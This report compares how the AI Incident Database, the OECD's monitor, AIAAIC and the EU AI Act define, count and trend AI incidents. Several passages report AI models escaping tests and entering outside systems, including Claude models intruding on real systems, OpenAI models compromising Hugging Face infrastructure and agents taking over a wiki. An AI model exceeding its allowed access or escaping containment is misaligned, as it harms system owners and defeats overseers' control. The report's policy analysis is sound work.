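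Article 55, by contrast, already applies. It requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", and the National Law Review lists reporting for such models among the duties that the amendment did not delay. But Article 3(49) defines a serious incident only for AI systems, and a model is a component of a system. The Commission's draft refers model providers to separate guidelines and to Commitment 9 of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

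Companies that sign the code agree to report within two to 15 days, depending on severity, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit organisation. They must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must also watch outside sources, including incident databases, so an AIID record could lead to a report to the EU. The code's timetable also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, which are missing from Article 3(49). Companies must report these within five days. The code also asks companies to consider near misses when they assess risks.

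Companies may report more than the Act requires. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about a dormant German wiki that its AI agents had taken over. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, could not match the event to any part of the definition in Article 3(49), since nobody had died, critical infrastructure had kept running and no published account pointed to a breach of fundamental rights. A company might file anyway because doing so carries little legal risk. The Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

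### Models that left their tests

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, after setup errors gave them internet access.

AIID would probably count this as an incident. The setup errors were also a cause, but the intrusions would not have happened in much the same way if the models had not acted. AIID normally excludes failures that stay inside testing, but these went beyond it. An editor would still have to identify the harm, such as access to private data or the cost of an investigation. If an outside intervention had stopped a model before it did any damage, the event could be a near harm instead.

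The OECD's answer depends more on what happened to the victims. Each intrusion would be an incident if it caused financial loss or violated someone's privacy, since the definition covers harm during development as well as use. If a model entered a system without harming it or breaching anybody's rights, the event would be a hazard. An intrusion alone does not qualify as a *serious* AI incident.

AIAAIC could include the case because Anthropic made it public and because an intrusion can cause harm. If the intrusions had never become public, they would not have met AIAAIC's definition.

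The models' behaviour would count as unexpected in EU law, so it would readily qualify as an incident under the Commission's draft. The required harm is harder to show, because an intrusion does not by itself kill anyone, irreversibly disrupt infrastructure or seriously damage property. A large leak of personal data might satisfy limb (c), even on the Commission's narrow reading. Otherwise, the case for reporting rests mainly on the code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, and on Article 55 rather than Article 73, because the event concerns a general-purpose model.

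A similar event occurred at OpenAI in July, when its models escaped a test and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office about it. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that the Act made that incident reportable but may not cover future ones. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there were, where the EU was affected and what the companies have changed since.

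## How the definitions change the counts and the trends

The AI Incident Database (AIID) recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The report also gives monthly figures for the OECD's incident monitor, AIM, which peaked at 435 in January 2026 and averaged 326 over six months. At that average rate, AIM would record about 3,900 incidents a year, nearly eleven times AIID's total for 2025.

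Hazards do not seem to explain the gap. Stanford HAI links to an AIM search that shows only events labelled as incidents, so its figures apparently exclude hazards. Including them would put AIM even further ahead. In spring 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in AIM, compared with 1,460 incidents in AIID. By mid-September, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards together. AIID has grown too. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports that the initiative has classified 1,600 AIID incidents.

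A recent total for AIAAIC alone is harder to find. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) pooled all three collections up to early September 2026. After screening AIM for hazards and merging duplicates, they had 9,001 incidents, 2,872 from AIID and AIAAIC combined and 6,129 from AIM alone. If AIID held about 1,600 incidents by then, AIAAIC probably added more than a thousand that AIID lacked.

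### Why AIM counts so many more

AIID accepts some near misses as incidents and the OECD does not, which should make AIID's count larger. The OECD's wider list of harms should make its own count larger. But most of the gap probably comes from how each project finds events and what it treats as one event.

AIM is almost entirely automated. The OECD has used the following method since November 2024:

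1. Event Registry, a news intelligence platform, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". AIM takes the events tagged with AI concepts, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model reads a summary of each event and filters out those that seem irrelevant. A larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models then classify each article from its own text, and the event takes the most common label. If two of its three articles describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard, even if the summary pointed to an incident.
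4. Another model writes a title and summary, and fills in details such as the type and severity of harm, from three articles by highly ranked outlets.
5. The software finds the ten existing entries most similar to the new one, and a model judges whether any of them belongs with it. If none does, AIM gains a new entry.

AIM adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to be counted as a separate event. Mengesha and colleagues think this has a real effect on the count, because newspapers often return to an incident months or years afterwards.

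AIM lists some things as incidents that AIID would usually classify differently. In an entry from 14 September 2026, AIM listed as an incident Iowa's decision on how to spend $126 million from a settlement with Meta over harm to children's mental health. AIID would normally treat the article as another report on an existing incident. AIM also listed an incident in which researchers showed that AI tools could match voters in the US state of Georgia to their ballots. AIID would usually call this an issue.

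AIM's hazards include warnings about AI. On 14 September it listed a warning by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, that foreign actors were using AI for espionage and disinformation. AIM labelled this a hazard on the grounds that no harm had yet occurred, so it adds to the combined total of incidents and hazards but not to the number of incidents. Eight of 17 consecutive entries dated 12 to 14 September were hazards, and all eight were warnings, expressions of concern or calls to slow down rather than near misses. Two seem to cover the same announcement by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI.

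Seventeen entries are a small sample, but they show AIM labelling hazards more loosely than the OECD's definition suggests. A minister's speech about a danger is not obviously a hazard itself. AIM's count of hazards could therefore rise just because officials and executives talk about AI more.

AIID relies on people to submit reports, and 123 named contributors made 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions it had received by spring 2026. Mengesha and colleagues found that most contributors submit articles they happen to read. Hoffmann and Frase (2023) noted in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* that more than 99% of AIID's reports were in English in March 2023. AIM, by contrast, covers news in many languages. Stanford HAI keeps AIID as its main source because it considers AIID's records more reliable than AIM's.

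AIID's editors also merge more. Under Atherton and McGregor's guide, they attach later articles to the existing incident, however late the articles appear. They can record a repeated failure as a variant, or as a new incident if a variant would hide distinct people or places. They may treat a coordinated campaign as one incident. Since October 2026 the guide has explicitly allowed a second incident for a part of the campaign worth finding separately, such as an attack with its own date and victim, but not for every post or target.

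One AIID incident can therefore represent one victim or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for cases in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among US users. They found two incidents in 2024, each about one person. In 2025 they found 12, which they estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Six of the 12 were individual cases, three were safety tests, and three were composite accounts, including one based on OpenAI's statement about its users. The composites presumably account for nearly all of the estimated conversations. The number of incidents grew sixfold from 2024 to 2025, while the estimated number of conversations grew at least 5,000-fold.

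Neither figure measures how much more dangerous chatbots became. Mengesha and colleagues explain that a raw count depends on how readily people report harm, how much they use AI and how often each use does harm. They recommend estimating harm and use separately, and giving no answer when the evidence is too limited.

### Two invented years

Even if everyone had the same information and counted single events, the definitions could produce different trends. Suppose a country has ten events in one year:

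- four lesser harms;
- one serious harm from a fault in a high-risk AI system;
- two near misses that outsiders stopped;
- three official warnings.

The next year it has three lesser harms, two serious ones, one near miss and eight warnings. In this example, the lesser harms are serious enough to count under AIID's definition but not under EU law, and AI was a necessary cause of every harm and near miss.

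| What is counted | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD incidents | 4 + 1 = 5 | 3 + 2 = 5 | None |
| OECD incidents and hazards, with warnings treated as AIM treats them | 5 + 2 + 3 = 10 | 5 + 1 + 8 = 14 | Up 40% |
| AIID incidents | 4 + 1 + 2 = 7 | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 | Down 14% |
| EU serious incidents | 1 | 2 | Up 100% |

Depending on the definition, a minister could truthfully say that incidents were stable, rising, falling or doubling. The combined OECD total rises only because of five more warnings. AIID's total falls because of one fewer near miss, even though serious harms doubled.

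If an outsider steps in just in time to prevent an injury, AIID counts one incident, the same as if somebody had been hurt. The OECD would count an incident only if the injury happened. The share of such events that end in injury could therefore rise sharply in a country from one year to the next without changing AIID's total.

AIAAIC's criteria do not determine which events in the example its editors would count, even if all the events become public. If the editors accepted only the harms, they would count five in both years. If they also accepted the near misses, the count would fall from seven to six. If they also recorded the warnings as controversies, the number of entries added each year would rise from ten to 14.

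### Breaks in the published series

The AI Index has changed databases. Its 2023 edition used AIAAIC and reported that incidents and controversies had increased 26-fold since 2012. The next edition used AIID. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) still has AIAAIC's term in its title, although the data now come from AIID through the AI Index.

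The 2026 edition uses AIID for every year from 2012 to 2025, so its chart doesn't switch databases. But the 26-fold increase comes from a different database, which includes controversies, so it shouldn't be extended with AIID's later figures. AIID's yearly count stayed below 100 until 2022.

The figures for past years also change. AIID dates an incident by when the event or the first harm occurred, if editors can establish that, rather than by when they added it. A 2025 event submitted in 2027 will therefore raise the total for 2025. In cases where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both when the harm began and the date under which a database listed it, the median gap was 117 days, and a quarter of the gaps were at least 485 days. The latest year in any chart is likely to be the least complete, and AIID's total of 362 for 2025 will probably grow.

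In November 2024 the OECD replaced the older machine-learning techniques it had used to select events for AIM, and it has been relabelling the earlier entries with the new method. Stanford HAI's chart of AIM data covers 2020 to early 2026, which includes the change. Until the OECD finishes the relabelling, some of the growth after 2024 may come from the new method.

The choice of denominator can reverse AIM's trend. The OECD reports that incidents have received more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share also falls when newspapers publish more articles about new products and company profits, so the decline doesn't mean AI has become safer. Measuring safety would require dividing the number of incidents by how much people use AI.

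### Sorting the same records by a stricter rule

A fairer way to see what a definition does is to apply different rules to the same records. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) did something close to this with 100 AIID incidents. Two annotators classified each incident independently, and others reviewed their work. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page gives the results:

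| Did harm happen? | Incidents | Severity | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm caused | 41 | Negligible | 46 |
| Near miss | 15 | Minor | 19 |
| Unclear or unknown | 44 | Moderate | 12 |
| | | Severe | 6 |
| | | Unclear or unknown | 16 |

If CSET's idea of harm roughly matches the OECD's, requiring actual harm would keep between 41 and 85 of the 100 incidents, depending on how the unclear cases are classified. Removing the 15 near misses would widen the gap between AIID and AIM only a little. The unclear cases matter more, and they can't be resolved under any definition without better evidence.

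AIID may have changed its own threshold. CSET rated the severity of 46 of the 100 incidents as "negligible", which it defined as minor inconvenience or expense that is easy to remedy. AIID's current guide requires more than ordinary inconvenience, so its editors might reject some of those incidents today.

The sample is limited because CSET created these categories in 2021, before chatbots and deepfakes became common in the database. The severity scale also covers harm that nearly happened, so a "severe" incident may not have hurt anyone. Only six incidents were rated severe, though eight involved a death.

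Hoffmann and Frase of CSET found that annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm than about injuries or financial loss. In one of their cases, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball and so missed the match. Some people would call this a disappointment for the fans, while others might count the referee's distress as harm.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative has rated the severity of every incident in AIID. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how a language model rates each incident in ten categories of harm, such as physical injury, financial loss and invasion of privacy. The initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). By its ratings, the number of incidents with moderate or high severity in several categories almost doubled from 2023 to 2024.

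This is a much larger sample than CSET's, but the ratings are uncertain. In spot checks, Mylius estimated that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. A later pilot, in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), compared two expert reviewers' ratings of ten incidents. Their agreement on the severity of harm was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several models did at least as well as the humans, but this is a low standard. A count of only severe incidents therefore depends on a judgement that experts make inconsistently.

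The reviewers agreed more on the EU AI Act's risk levels, at 0.56. Four of the eight models initially did worse than chance at assigning these levels. One matched the humans after the researchers clarified its instructions, but they tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents. The risk levels describe systems rather than events, and a trivial error by a high-risk hiring system is not a serious incident. MIT's chart of incidents by risk level therefore does not estimate how many reports the EU would receive.

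MIT's other classifications show that fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a growing share of AIID's incidents between 2021 and 2025, while the share caused by systems that failed at their task or behaved unreliably fell. Deliberate misuse accounts for 43% of all incidents in the pooled data of Allmendinger and colleagues. Under the European Commission's draft reading, a criminal's use of a tool that works as designed may not count as an "incident". An EU count could therefore grow more slowly than AIID's for years, because it would leave out much of the fastest-growing category.

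### Would a common form help?

The OECD proposes its 2025 common reporting framework as a remedy. AIM already fills in some of the framework's fields, such as country, industry and the people affected. The OECD is developing a public submission process that follows the framework, and plans to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities. If every collection recorded whether harm had happened and how severe it was, researchers could compare the same kinds of event across collections.

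That would be a real improvement, but organisations that use the same form can still have different thresholds for recording an event. In the invented example, an EU authority that adopted the form would still hold one record from the first year and two from the second. Filtering could not recover the lesser harms, because nobody had to report them.

Pooling existing databases has a similar limit. Allmendinger and colleagues screened AIM's events for harm but accepted the selections of AIID and AIAAIC, so their 9,001 incidents may include some of AIID's near harms. They also told the model to keep records separate when it was unclear whether they described the same incident, because a duplicate does less damage than a lost case. This rule is sensible for research but tends to raise the total.

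Official reports may be no easier to compare. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) identifies 27 provisions that require or recommend some form of reporting. Most name a body to notify but leave the trigger, the deadline or both undefined, so the number of reports cannot measure the number of serious incidents.

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) criticises the EU AI Act for giving developers no measurable threshold for "serious harm to a person's health". California's law on frontier AI has thresholds that are easy to apply, including death or serious injury to more than 50 people and more than $1 billion in property damage, but they miss a breach that causes psychological harm to 10,000 users. The EU's rules on digital resilience in finance fall in between, with triggers such as 100,000 affected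 clients, an outage of more than 24 hours or a loss above €100,000.

A common form would probably be most useful if it asked for a severity rating and for quantities such as how many people were hurt and how much money they lost. Each body could then apply its own threshold, and researchers could apply the same threshold to all the records.
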